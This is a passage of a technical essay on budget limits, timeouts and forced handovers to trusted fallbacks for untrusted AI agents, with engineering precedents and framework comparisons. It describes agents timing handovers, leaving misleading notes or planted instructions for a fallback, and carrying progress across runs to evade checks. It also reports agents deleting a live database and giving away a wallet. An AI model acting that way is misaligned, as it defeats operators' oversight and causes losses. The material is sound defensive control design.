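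This guarantee can stop the scheduler from running a primary that would usually have finished. If the primary takes 9 units and the alternate takes 5, they don't both fit into 10 units, so the alternate is the only one the scheduler can safely run. *A fault-tolerant scheduling problem* (Liestman and Campbell, 1986) describes the mechanism as trading the accuracy of results for precise timing.

Campbell's group was building an experimental version on top of a "recovery cache", which saves the old values of variables so that the alternate can start from a clean state. The cache can restore a program's memory, but it can't reverse actions outside the program, such as a completed bank transfer.

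The seL4 operating-system kernel can also start trusted code when a program runs out of time. It gives each thread, or strand of a program, a budget of processor time for each period, and takes the processor away when the thread has used that budget. The thread then normally waits for its next period, but if the developer has set up a timeout handler, the kernel sends a message to this separate program instead. The handler can give the thread more time, reset it to a known state, or stop it permanently. The handler needs its own budget so that the failed thread cannot delay it.

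An operator who used seL4 for an agent would have to add a limit for the whole run, because the kernel's budgets refill every period. The timeout also depends on processor time, so a thread that sleeps doesn't trigger it. And the kernel controls only its own machine, so stopping a thread has no effect on an order it has already sent to a bank.

### Choosing a fallback

The operator can choose between four main types of fallback, or combine them:

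| Fallback | Readiness | Competence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stop | Needs only the gate and revocation | Leaves everything as the agent left it | Almost none |
| Fixed program | Needs regular tests and its own reserve | Handles situations its developers foresaw | Usually seconds, with a limit that tests can check |
| Weaker trusted model | Also needs a working model service | Can interpret unfamiliar records, but makes mistakes | Seconds to minutes |
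| Person | Depends on working hours and attention | Best in unfamiliar situations, after time to understand them | Minutes to days |

Just stopping the agent is enough if nothing gets worse while the system is idle. For example, a research agent that only reads documents can be stopped at any point. Stopping isn't enough for the accounts agent, because a pending payment may still go out afterward.

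A weaker model may have trustworthy aims and still be easy to fool. It would read the same supplier emails as the agent, including any forged ones, and be less able to notice that something is wrong. The operator can let it sort the queue and suggest what to do, while a fixed program keeps control of the payments.

People are often too slow to make the first response, even when they see the danger. In the F-16 incident that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the student was unconscious, and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed an order to recover when the student's aircraft was at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. The student's aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in less than ten seconds, and the automatic system pulled it up at about the time of the third call. Drivers who have to take over from an automated car at short notice face a similar problem.

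The accounts company therefore uses a fixed program to freeze the payments within seconds, and a person then decides what to do with them. The person can take until the next morning, as long as the payments stay frozen.

The fallback can fail too. Burrows reports that the code for replacing a failed Chubby server, which ran much less often than the rest of the system, was "a rich source of interesting bugs". A fallback that runs once a year may have an expired password or be written for a ledger format that the company has since changed. The operator can find such faults by regularly triggering real handovers, even when nothing has gone wrong.

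The design should also limit the damage if the fallback fails. If the payment service sends money only after the fallback or a person has approved the payment, a crash of the whole system leaves the payments unsent. The fallback's actions should be safe to repeat. Freezing a payment twice has the same effect as freezing it once, so a fallback that crashes halfway can start over. If the fallback hangs and a person takes over, the person needs a new fencing number so that the fallback can't interfere if it recovers.

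### Checking before each step that the fallback can take over

A fallback may be in good working order and still receive control too late. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, present a design that checks for this before every step. It has an advanced controller, a backup controller and a trusted decision module, and works as follows:

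1. The advanced controller proposes the next command.
2. The backup controller plans a sequence that starts with this command and ends somewhere safe. A car might steer to the side of the road and stop.
3. The decision module simulates the sequence and checks that the system stays safe throughout and indefinitely afterwards.
4. If the sequence passes, the module carries out the first command and stores the rest as the new backup plan. If the sequence fails or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the plan it already has.

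The system must start with a safe plan. The decision module replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan, and the rest of a safe plan is still safe after its first command. The system therefore has a safe plan at every step, whatever the two controllers propose. Even the backup controller can be faulty, because the guarantee depends only on the decision module and its model of the system.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in a simulation where neural networks steered a group of F-16s across a circle. Two aircraft collided without the checks, but with them 15 aircraft crossed safely and kept 1,500 feet apart.

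The guarantee depends on an accurate model of how the system will respond. Engineers have such models for aircraft, but not for suppliers or email recipients. The idea can still be applied to an office agent's actions when their effects are predictable. For example, the accounts gate could allow a payment only if it first goes into a queue that the fallback can freeze. It would block an instant transfer, because the fallback could not recover the money.

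The operator also needs to prepare for half-finished work. If the agent debits one account and credits another in separate tool calls, its budget can run out between the two calls. The operator can prevent a partial transfer by giving the agent a single tool that makes both entries in one database transaction, which saves both changes or neither.

No single transaction covers both the company's ledger and the bank, so the fallback has to rely on the gate's stored record of payment orders, some of which may have unknown outcomes. *Agent libOS* marks a long-running task as needing attention while an outcome is unknown, and does not let it continue automatically. It also treats any future function for undoing an action as a new operation that needs its own permission. Similarly, the accounts fallback needs permission to reverse a ledger entry, because the right to freeze payments doesn't cover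 it.

### When the agent chooses the moment

An agent that can count its tool calls can decide what state the system will be in when it runs out of calls and has to hand over control. An outsider can also influence when the handover happens, using documents that make the agent waste its budget. The fallback therefore has to cope with any state the agent can bring about, however unlikely in an ordinary run.

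Suppose the fallback freezes payments one at a time, at one second each, and has a reserve of 30 seconds. Ordinary runs have about six pending payments, so the fallback passes every test. But an untrusted agent could queue 500 payments before its budget runs out, and the fallback would then need more than eight minutes to freeze them. To prevent this, the gate can allow at most 30 pending payments, or the payment service can offer one command that freezes them all.

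The agent could also run out of its budget on a Friday evening, when nobody will look at the queue until Monday. Either the frozen state has to be acceptable for a whole weekend, or the company needs someone on call.

The agent can leave behind material that misleads the fallback. It might leave a note in the queue telling the accounts department that all six payments are verified and ready for release, or one containing instructions aimed at a weaker model. The fallback should take its facts from the ledger, the payment service and the gateway's log, and mark the agent's notes as unverified.

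Checks should stay just as strict when the budget runs out. If the fallback automatically approved overdue invoices to clear the queue, an agent or an attacker could get a forged invoice paid by adding it to the queue and using up the budget.

### The accounts agent's handover

The accounts agent has just used its fiftieth tool call to look up a supplier's record. It has spent $4.69 and about 11 minutes. Six payments are pending, and one payment order sent to the bank has had no reply. In the ledger, the agent has debited an account but not yet made the matching credit, because this company still uses separate tools for the two entries. A script is running, and a job to email suppliers will start at six o'clock.

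1. **The gate closes.** The supplier lookup finishes, but the model doesn't receive the result. The gate refuses every further action.
2. **The resources change numbers.** The operator's software gives the fallback number 8 and sends this number to the ledger, the payment service and the mail gateway. From then on, they refuse commands with the agent's number 7. If one of them doesn't acknowledge the change, the software waits for the agent's ten-second lease to expire there.
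3. **The agent's processes end.** The operating system kills the agent's whole process group, including the script. The email job remains on the schedule, but the mail gateway will refuse its messages.
4. **The software tests the cut-off.** It sends a harmless request with the agent's old credentials to each of the three services, and each one refuses it.
5. **The software reads the records.** It finds the six pending payments, the debit without a credit, and the bank order with an unknown outcome.
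6. **The fallback secures the payments.** It freezes all six with one command, using its own credentials and its 30-second reserve. It marks the ledger entry as incomplete. It does not resend the bank order, because the bank may already have paid it.
7. **The fallback passes on the queue.** The accounts department receives the remaining invoices, the services' records, and the agent's notes, which the fallback has marked as unverified. If the fallback doesn't report success within 30 seconds, a separate timer alerts the manager on call. The payments stay unsent in the meantime because nobody has approved them.

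An employee then asks the bank what happened to the order, corrects the ledger entry, and deletes the email job. The employee checks each of the six payments against its invoice before releasing it.

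## How large a budget may be, and what running out does and does not guarantee

The accounts agent's handover froze six pending payments, but it could not recall any payment the bank had already made. How well a trigger protects the company therefore depends on how much harm the agent can do before its budget runs out. For some physical machines, engineers can calculate a time budget short enough to prevent any damage, even if an attacker has full control until the budget ends.

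### A time budget with a safety proof

*Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes such a budget for machines whose control software an attacker may have taken over. The system repeatedly restarts the controller and reloads its software from read-only memory, which removes anything the attacker has installed. It doesn't try to detect attacks, and each restart only has to come before an attacker has had time to damage the machine.

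A cycle begins with a short period in which the network and debugging connections stay off so that nobody can break in. A simple safety controller keeps the machine stable while the software calculates how long the machine could withstand the worst possible commands and sets a timer for the next restart. The connections then come back on, and the main controller runs until the timer expires.

The calculation uses two sets of states. *S* contains every state in which the machine is within its limits. *R* contains the states from which the safety controller can keep it within those limits forever. The other symbols are:

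- *x*, the machine's current state
- δ, the time until the next restart
- *T*ᵣ, the time a reboot takes
- *T*ₐ, the time the safety controller has after the reboot to bring the machine into *R*
- Reach[≤ *t*](*x*, UC), all the states the machine could pass through from *x* within time *t* if an untrusted controller, UC, may give any command
- Reach[= *t*](*x*, UC), the states it could be in at exactly time *t*
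- SC, the safety controller, which can take the place of UC in either expression

Let *Y* = Reach[= δ + *T*ᵣ](*x*, UC), the states the machine could be in when the reboot ends. A restart after δ is safe if three conditions hold:

1. Reach[≤ δ + *T*ᵣ](*x*, UC) ⊆ *S*. Whatever the attacker does, the machine stays within its limits until the reboot is complete.
2. Reach[≤ *T*ₐ](*Y*, SC) ⊆ *S*. The machine also stays within its limits while the safety controller is recovering it.
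3. Reach[= *T*ₐ](*Y*, SC) ⊆ *R*. At the end of the recovery, the machine is in a state that the safety controller can keep safe forever.

The proof has three cases, because the machine could leave its limits before the reboot ends, during the recovery, or afterwards. The first two conditions rule out the first two cases, and the third rules out the last.

Suppose a room is at 25°C and must stay below 30°C, and an attacker running the heaters at full power could warm it by at most one degree every 20 minutes. The room would take at least 100 minutes to reach the limit. If a reboot takes ten seconds, the first condition is met as long as the restart begins before 99 minutes and 50 seconds have passed. But a heated floor keeps warming the room after the heaters are off, so the second condition requires an earlier restart.

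To find a safe δ, the software starts with a guess and tests the three conditions. If they hold, it saves the guess and tries a slightly longer time; otherwise, it tries a shorter one. After a fixed period, it takes the last time that passed and subtracts the time spent searching. If nothing usable is left, the machine stays isolated while the safety controller moves it further from its limits, and the search starts again from a new sensor reading. The budget therefore depends on the machine's state, and a machine close to its limits gets less time.

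The timer has to work even if the attacker controls the main computer. Abdi and his co-authors used a separate microcontroller connected to the main board's reset pin. After each restart, it accepts one value for the timer and then ignores further messages until it triggers the next restart. The attacker cannot extend the budget because the software sets the timer before the connections come back on.

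### How long the safe intervals are

Abdi and colleagues tested the method on a laboratory helicopter attached to a stand and on a simulated warehouse. The helicopter's rotors had to avoid hitting the surface below, and the warehouse temperature had to stay between 20°C and 30°C.

| | Longest safe interval | Reboot time | Average availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter | 1.23 seconds | 0.39 seconds | 64.3% |
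| Warehouse | 6,235 seconds (about 1 hour 44 minutes) | 10 seconds (assumed) | 99.9% |

Availability is the share of time in which the main controller is running. The averages give more weight to the states in which each machine usually operates. The helicopter's availability could not exceed 76 percent even at its longest safe interval, because every 1.23 seconds of operation requires a 0.39-second reboot and further time for the isolated period.

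The helicopter never touched the surface in any of the attack tests. One attack killed the main controller and another fed it false sensor readings. In the most severe test, malicious software switched off the fans as soon as each isolated period ended. The helicopter spent most of its time rebooting or recovering and made no progress along its path. In the warehouse test, the attacker turned on both heaters on a 45°C day, and the system restarted before the room passed 30°C.

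The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The stored software contains no malicious code, although it may have bugs, and nobody can change the stored copy.
- The attacker cannot tamper with the timer.
- The sensors report correctly and the motors or heaters obey their commands. The attacker has no physical access to them and cannot jam the sensors.
- Attacks need an outside connection, so the software can be trusted while the connections are off.

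The theorem allows any command after the isolated period, so an untrusted AI model could also serve as the main controller, provided none of its code runs during that period. But a restart would not make the model trustworthy, because it reloads the same model.

*Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues, 2018) describes a later design by some of the same researchers, in which a watchdog restarts the computer when the safety software fails to run on time. The design handles crashes and bugs in the main controller, which may be a neural network. It does not cover faults that change the safety software's logic, so an attacker who could rewrite that software might also keep the watchdog from firing. A timer that always expires does not have this weakness.

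### Inertia and software

The proof works because a machine needs time to reach a dangerous state. A heater has a maximum output and a room has mass, so the temperature cannot jump from 25°C to 35°C. In the simplest case, let ρ be the most harm the machine can do per second and *M* the most harm the operator can accept. If the handover takes *h* seconds, the time budget δ must satisfy

ρ·(δ + *h*) ≤ *M*

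Most software has no natural value for ρ. A program can pay $4 or $40,000 in the same fraction of a second, and a command to delete a database is no longer than one to delete a single row. If ρ is unbounded, no positive time budget satisfies the inequality.

Operators can add inertia deliberately, for example with a rate limit. If the company's payment service releases at most $500 a minute, the accounts agent can pay out at most $7,500 in 15 minutes, and another $250 during a 30-second handover. The limit has to apply to the total value, because a limit of ten payments a minute would still allow ten payments of $40,000.

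Delaying the agent's actions also works. Suppose the bank receives each payment an hour after the agent orders it. The agent's run and the handover together take at most 15 minutes and 30 seconds, so the fallback takes over in time to stop every payment the agent has ordered. If a run ends without a handover, somebody still has to check the payments within the hour.

### Damage within seconds

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had been working on a routine task in a test environment. The company's founder said it deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds with a single request to the hosting company Railway, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. The outage lasted 30 hours,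 according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account of the deletion. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that gave it control of the whole account. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the interface the agent used carried them out immediately. The customer could not undo the deletion alone, but Railway later recovered all the data.

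A budget of 15 minutes or 50 tool calls would not have prevented the deletion, which took one call and 1 percent of the allowed time. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the interface the agent used, and it now also delays the deletion of backups. These delays add artificial inertia, which gives a fallback time to act.

In February 2026 Lobstar Wilde, a trading agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet, meant to send a stranger on the social network X about 52,439 tokens but sent 52,439,283, its entire holding, ChainCatcher reported. The transfer could not be reversed because it was made on a blockchain. *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) puts its value at the time at roughly $250,000, while the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) puts it at $441,000.

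Explanations for the transfer also differ. One observer suspected a decimal-place error. The agent's developer said a tool error had forced a restart, after which the agent recovered its personality from its logs but not the state of its wallet, and mistook its entire holdings for a small sum it could give away. In either case, a limit of 100,000 tokens per run, enforced outside the agent, would have prevented the transfer, as would a wallet that held only what its owner was willing to lose.

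Ye and Tan similarly see their scheme as mainly valuable for runs with many calls. If one action can do all the harm, there may be no later action to stop.

### Budgets in the unit of the harm

In the accounts example, a $40,000 payment might need only 3 cents of model use. At that rate, a $5 budget covers 166 such payments, totaling $6.64 million. The limit of 50 tool calls is tighter but still allows $2 million in payments, and the company did not choose either total.

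The earlier bound on actions explains the problem. A budget *B* with a minimum charge *d* allows at most *B*/*d* actions. If one action can do at most *H* dollars of harm, then

total harm ≤ *H*·*B*/*d*

Lowering *B* does little when *H* is $40,000 and nothing useful when *H* has no limit. The company could cap each payment at $1,000, which would reduce the maximum for 50 calls to $50,000. It could count the harm more directly by giving the agent a payment budget and deducting the full value of each payment. If that budget is $10,000, the gate refuses the $40,000 payment, however little model use it requires. The same limit applies to the total if the agent splits the payment into 400 transfers.

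Other jobs need budgets in other units. A database agent's budget could limit how many records it changes or deletes, and an email agent's could limit how many outside recipients it contacts. For an agent with a mixed set of tools, the operator could count irreversible actions. The service that carries out an action should provide the count, because one call can have many effects.

The budget can be no larger than the most the company can afford to lose, and no smaller than the amount an honest run needs. If a normal queue contains $18,000 of payments but the company can only bear a loss of $10,000, no budget meets both limits. The company then has to split the queue, have a person approve the larger payments, or keep the agent away from payments.

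Counting the full value of every payment can be too strict, because the company may recover part of it. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) instead charges each action for the loss likely to remain after cancellations, refunds and other recovery. Trusted software, never the agent, sets the charge, and it charges an action of unknown type at the highest rate that might apply.

Mohammadi tested this in a simulation with 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and their company would accept a possible loss of at most $250,000 a day. A supplier's price alert gave all the agents a reason to buy at once. With limits only on the size of each order and on each agent's rate of ordering, the group exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents, the factor was 48.

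A shared budget kept the loss within the tolerance in all 300 runs. It charged 52 percent of each order's value, because 95 percent of orders would lose no more than that after recovery. A $15,000 order used $7,800 of the budget, which could cover 32 such orders. Since orders lost only 25 percent on average, the actual loss was about half the tolerance. The budget admitted all the routine orders before the price alert, but only 14 percent of the orders in the rush that followed. Some of the orders it refused would have been good purchases.

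The simulation also included a circuit breaker that stopped all the agents once observed losses reached the limit. Losses reached 1.03 times the limit when the breaker received loss data instantly and 2.2 times when the data was delayed. A budget therefore has to count an action's harm before the action is taken, as with any other reservation.

According to Mohammadi, the gate can guarantee that charges never exceed the budget, but actual losses can still exceed it if prices are out of date, somebody has misclassified an action, or many orders fail for the same reason. In the simulation, a refund of 75 percent was typical, but if a supplier went bankrupt, every order with it might lose its full value at once.

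### Knight Capital's missing limits

The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 because ordinary software, not AI, kept sending orders and no automatic limit on the total stopped it. The US securities regulator, the SEC, describes the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

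Knight's order router split customers' large orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old part of the program, Power Peg, had once counted the shares bought or sold to determine when an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 and moved the counting function elsewhere in 2005, without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on only seven of the eight servers. The eighth still had the Power Peg code, and the new code used the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

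On the morning of 1 August, 212 customer orders reached that server. Without its count, Power Peg could not detect when a customer order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. It ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short.

A limit on the size of each trade would have done little to stop millions of small ones. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted positions, but the limit was not connected to the software that sent orders. If the positions had grown at a steady rate, the account would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

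Staff could see the positions grow on a screen that did not show the limits or raise an alarm, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no written procedure for disconnecting a faulty system from the market. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg there too and made things worse.

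The final loss was about 7 percent of the $6.65 billion in positions, and nobody could know its size until Knight had closed those positions. The value of the positions was a cruder measure of harm, but a gate could have calculated it before each order. The SEC faulted Knight for having no such gate on the firm's total exposure. It also noted that the position limits of some trading groups ignored outstanding orders, which is the same error as checking an agent's budget without counting its reservations.

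### Harm that has no unit

Much of the harm an agent can do is hard to count, unlike money or records. If the accounts agent emails a customer list to a stranger, the mail server logs one recipient, the same as for a harmless reminder, but the harm depends on who receives the list and what they do with it. A subtle error in a tax filing or a false accusation against a supplier is just as hard to measure in advance.

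Operators can estimate such harm instead. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives each action an estimated probability of being wrong and a score from 0 to 1 for how serious the error would be. It multiplies the two to estimate the action's expected harm, then deducts the result from a budget for the run. If each deduction is at least as large as the action's true expected harm, given what was known when the action was approved, the total expected harm of the actions that run directly stays within the budget.

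Charging the budget for each action's expected loss limits the average loss but not the worst case. Suppose a $40,000 payment has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, so its charge is $400. A budget of $4,000 allows ten such payments, and a single error among them still costs $40,000. The probability is also hard to estimate for an agent with its own aims, since it may behave well until it can gain enough from a harmful action. A limit on total payments doesn't require this estimate.

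Risk budgets can make seriously harmful errors more common. Zhang and colleagues simulated runs of 20 actions in which their system decided which actions to check, simulate first or send to a person. Seriously harmful errors occurred in 7.02 percent of runs without a budget for the run and 11.82 percent of runs with one, with the same amount of computation spent on checking. Once the budget ran out, the system sent even low-risk actions for checking, which left less checking for dangerous ones earlier in the run. The researchers assumed how well each kind of check works rather than measuring it. Their budget also triggered extra checks instead of ending the run, so the result is not evidence against a hard cap on payments.

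An action that could do unacceptable harm even once needs a budget of zero. The operator can withhold the tool for that action or require a person's approval each time. Approval uses up human attention, which *Beyond Code Generation*, a 2026 paper on AI in software development, treats as a budget for each task, alongside one for money and computing and one for risk. A person who has to approve 200 actions a day may stop reading them carefully.

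### What exhaustion guarantees

When a budget runs out, the trigger itself guarantees only a limit on further consumption. The other things an operator may want after a run need separate measures:

| Desired result | Does exhaustion guarantee it? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The agent consumes little or nothing more | Yes, up to the overshoot bound | An accurate meter and a gate the agent cannot bypass |
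| The system is in a safe state | No | A fallback that can manage any state the agent may leave |
| The agent's effects are undone | No | Actions that stay reversible until the fallback or a person has dealt with them |
| The task is finished | No | Another agent or a person who can complete it |
| Total harm stays limited over many runs | No | A harm budget that covers all the runs |

Limiting what an agent consumes does not guarantee a safe state. Switching the helicopter off after 1.23 seconds would enforce the time budget, but the helicopter would crash. The theorem's second and third conditions prevent this by ensuring that the safety controller can still recover the helicopter when it takes over.

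An ongoing attack can also stop a system from making progress even while the system stays safe. Romagnoli, Krogh and Sinopoli (2018), in *Design of Software Rejuvenation for CPS Security Using Invariant Sets*, calculate how long a machine may run before its software needs refreshing, and how long a safety controller then needs to recover the machine. They can guarantee that the machine stays safe under attack, but it completes its missions only if the attacks are not persistent. Similarly, someone who sends the accounts agent enough junk each morning to use up its budget may never get a payment out of it, but can stop the company from ever reconciling its invoices.

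Some systems also need a break between attacks to stay safe. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) compares at least ten protective designs by how long a machine can safely spend in each condition, such as compromised, restarting or normal. In one design, an attack corrupts the controller for at most two control cycles and the repair takes two more, so the machine must tolerate four cycles of disruption. To survive another attack, it must first operate normally for a minimum number of cycles. Similarly, an operator who restarts an agent straight after a handover may start the new run before anyone has cleaned up after the old one.

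### Harm across repeated runs

Small harm budgets add up over many runs. If the accounts agent may pay out $1,000 per run and runs ten times a day, it can pay out $2.5 million over 250 working days unless a second budget limits the total over a longer period. Mohammadi's system sets budgets over short periods to limit sudden bursts and over long periods to limit slow campaigns.

If a budget resets at a fixed time, the agent can use up to twice the budget in a short period around the reset. With a limit of $10,000 per calendar day, the agent could pay $10,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $10,000 two minutes later. Applying the limit to the previous 24 hours at all times prevents this.

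Restarting more often can either reduce or increase the chance of harm. Abdi and colleagues analysed this for machines such as drones, where the intervals their theorem allows may be too short to be practical. They considered restarts at fixed intervals longer than the theorem permits, which therefore carry some risk.

Let *P*(*t*) be the probability that an attacker damages the machine within time *t* if it never restarts. With a restart every δ, the probability *Q*(*t*) is

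*Q*(*t*) = *Q*(*k*δ) + (1 − *Q*(*k*δ))·*P*(*t* − *k*δ)

where *k* is the number of complete intervals so far. The first term covers damage in earlier intervals. The second is the probability that the machine has survived them, multiplied by the probability of damage so far in the current one. The formula assumes that every restart puts the attacker back at the beginning.

If *p* is the probability of damage in one full interval, the formula gives a total probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ after *k* intervals. After 100 intervals, the risk is 63 percent if *p* is 1 percent, and about 10 percent if *p* is 0.1 percent. In both cases it approaches certainty if the restarts continue for long enough, so restarts slow the accumulation of risk but do not cap the total.

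Whether restarts help depends on when damage is likely. In one of the paper's examples, the risk peaks 80 time units after the start and the machine restarts every 20. Each interval ends long before the peak, so the restarts reduce the risk considerably. They help less when the peak comes at 30 units, because more of the danger falls within the first 20.

In another example, the risk peaks at 30 units and again at 350. Without restarts, a machine that gets past the first peak is fairly safe until the second, but a machine that restarts every 20 units keeps repeating the dangerous early period. Between about 100 and 380 units, the machine that restarts is more likely to have suffered damage than the one that doesn't.

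Suppose the accounts agent would need 120 tool calls to find a way around the payment checks. If each run is limited to 50 calls and nothing carries over between runs, it never gets that far. But suppose instead that it reads the supplier inbox at the start of each run, and that a forged email there has a 1 percent chance each time of leading it to make a bad payment. Replacing one long run a day with five short ones then raises the daily risk from 1 percent to almost 5 percent.

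The benefit of short runs also disappears if the agent can carry progress from one run to the next. An agent that can save notes in a shared folder can make 50 calls in the first run, 50 in the second and the last 20 in the third. An outside attacker can also learn from failed attempts. Abdi and his co-authors acknowledge that a restart leaves the security hole open, so their system changes the order in which it creates and runs tasks after each restart to make the same attack harder to repeat. For an AI agent, the operator would have to clear its files, stored memory and scheduled jobs, while keeping the count of the harm it has done.

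## Budgets in agent frameworks and cloud services

Agent frameworks such as Docker Agent, LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK let developers limit a run. But the count usually resets with the next run or session, and reaching the limit usually stops the agent without putting a fallback in charge. Cloud providers can enforce monthly limits that the agent cannot edit, but their usage figures may arrive too late to stop a fast agent.

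### Docker Agent

Docker Agent, from the software company Docker, runs agents that a developer describes in a configuration file. According to Docker's *Budget*, the file can limit the money, tokens and working time a run uses. Each limit is optional, and by default a run has no budget.

The accounts company could set its $5 and 15-minute limits this way, but not its limit of 50 tool calls, because a Docker budget does not count tool calls. A separate setting, `max_iterations`, limits how many times the agent's loop runs.

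The token limit covers everything the model reads and writes during the run, including cached text. When a conversation gets too long, the framework can have a model replace it with a summary. This shortens the conversation but does not lower the token count, which also includes the tokens used to write the summary.

Sub-agents can share a budget if the developer names it and lists that name under each agent that should use it. In Docker's example, two agents share a budget of 3 cents for work in the command line. Docker explains that with separate budgets, a run could multiply its limit by creating more sub-agents.

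An agent can draw on several budgets at once, and the whole run can have its own budget too. The first budget to run out stops the entire run, even if other agents have plenty left. If a developer misspells a budget's name, Docker Agent rejects the file when it loads, so the mistake cannot leave an agent without a limit.

Docker Agent checks the limits between turns and does not interrupt a model call or tool that has already started, so a run can exceed its budget by whatever the turn in progress uses. Docker's sample message shows $0.0312 spent out of $0.0300, which is 4 percent over. Checking between turns keeps the check out of the code that handles the model's reply as it arrives.

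Agents can overshoot time budgets by much more. One of Docker's examples is an unattended agent with a 15-minute budget that can run commands on the computer. If it starts a three-hour command in the fourteenth minute, the run lasts more than three hours. Docker recommends leaving some headroom.

### What Docker's count leaves out

Docker's time limit counts only the time agents spend on their turns. Docker excluded idle time so that the budget could not run out while the user reads, types or takes a break. Scripts that keep running after a turn ends do not count either, so an operator who needs control back within 15 minutes of real time has to add a separate timer.

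The cost limit covers only model replies that Docker Agent can price. A model it does not recognise, such as one on a company's own server, adds nothing to the total. Docker Agent displays a warning and marks the total as containing unpriced spending, but it lets the run continue. An operator can enter a price for the model in the configuration file or set a token limit, which does not depend on prices.

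The count lasts for the whole session, so starting a new session resets it but sending another message does not. The counters exist only in memory, so restarting the server also sets them to zero, even when Docker Agent reloads the stored conversation and its total cost. An operator could prevent this by loading the saved total into the budget. Agents that run through an external program, using the `harness` setting, bypass all of Docker's budget checks.

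The operator also has to keep the configuration file and the program that starts sessions out of the agent's reach.

When a budget runs out, Docker Agent ends the run without offering to continue and displays a message naming the setting the user would have to raise. When an agent reaches `max_iterations`, Docker Agent instead asks the user whether to continue.

Docker Agent also sends an event that other software can detect, and it triggers a notification hook, where developers can attach their own code. An operator could use either to start a fallback. But none of these steps revokes the agent's credentials, ends its leftover scripts or checks the state of the ledger, so the budget alone stops the agent without handing over control.

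In automated tests, Docker records whether the budget stopped a run separately from the test result. A test can pass even though the budget cut the run short, so an operator who looks only at the pass rate may not notice that agents regularly run out of budget.

### Steps, turns and errors in other frameworks

LangGraph, made by LangChain, represents an agent's work as a graph of steps. A run ends with an error when it has used its maximum number of steps, according to LangChain's *GraphRecursionError*. A developer sets the maximum when starting the run, and LangChain's example sets it to 1,000. The limit is meant to catch infinite loops, and LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* gives a faulty graph as the usual cause.

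The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, limits the number of turns. In each turn it calls the model and runs whatever tools the model requests, so a reply that requests 20 tool calls still uses one turn. According to OpenAI, exceeding the maximum raises a `MaxTurnsExceeded` error. The toolkit also has "handoffs", in which the model passes the conversation to another agent. These differ from a forced handover because the model decides when they happen, and the loop continues with the new agent.

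The table compares these limits with two systems from earlier sections, Microsoft's TokenOps and Snowflake's budgets for agents on its data platform.

| System | What it counts | When it checks | What happens at the limit | What resets or extends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Agent budget | Dollars, tokens and working time | Between turns | The run ends, with a message and an event | A new session or a restart |
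| Docker Agent `max_iterations` | Passes through the loop | Between turns | The user can let the agent continue | The user's consent |
| LangGraph | Steps in the graph | Between steps | An error ends the run | A new run |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns | Between turns | An error ends the run | A new run |
| TokenOps | Dollars | Before each model call | A cheaper model takes over at about 80 percent, and the run halts at the cap | A new run |
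| Snowflake | Credits | Periodically, with a delay of up to eight hours | The administrator's programs run, and can remove access | A new month |

None of these provides a complete handover by itself. Snowflake comes closest because reaching the limit triggers another program that can remove the agent's access. That program could also start a fallback, but it may do so eight hours late. TokenOps saves money by switching to a cheaper model during the run, but that model gets the agent's job and authority without being a trusted fallback.

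When an agent reaches Docker's `max_iterations` limit, it stops and a person decides whether it continues. If the person agrees, the agent carries on with the same credentials. For an untrusted agent, the person would need to see what it has done so far, from a record the agent cannot alter.

LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK leave the next step to the developer, whose program can catch the error and start something else. In a post on LangChain's forum, *Gracefully handling GraphRecursionError from subgraphs so the parent agent can retry*, a developer whose sub-agent sometimes reaches its limit asks how the parent agent can try again with different settings, switch to a safe path, or record the error and continue.

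The safe path could become a handover if a fixed program follows it and the sub-agent loses its permissions. Retrying is riskier because the step count restarts with each attempt, so ten attempts with a limit of 50 steps each allow 500 steps.

A fallback also needs information about what the agent did. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user of OpenAI's toolkit reports losing access to the final output and the last tool result when a run reached its limit, even though the agent seemed to have completed some of the work. Catching the error and retrying once produced the same error.

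Khan quotes a maintainer of OpenAI's toolkit on what it offers when an agent runs out of turns: "We don't have anything amazing here right now".

### Alerts and hard caps

A budget on a cloud account may only alert the customer when spending passes a set amount, whereas a hard cap makes the service refuse further use. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports on Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, whose account had a budget of 10 Australian dollars (about $7). An attacker found a forgotten access key in a project Davies had published and sent more than 60,000 requests overnight.

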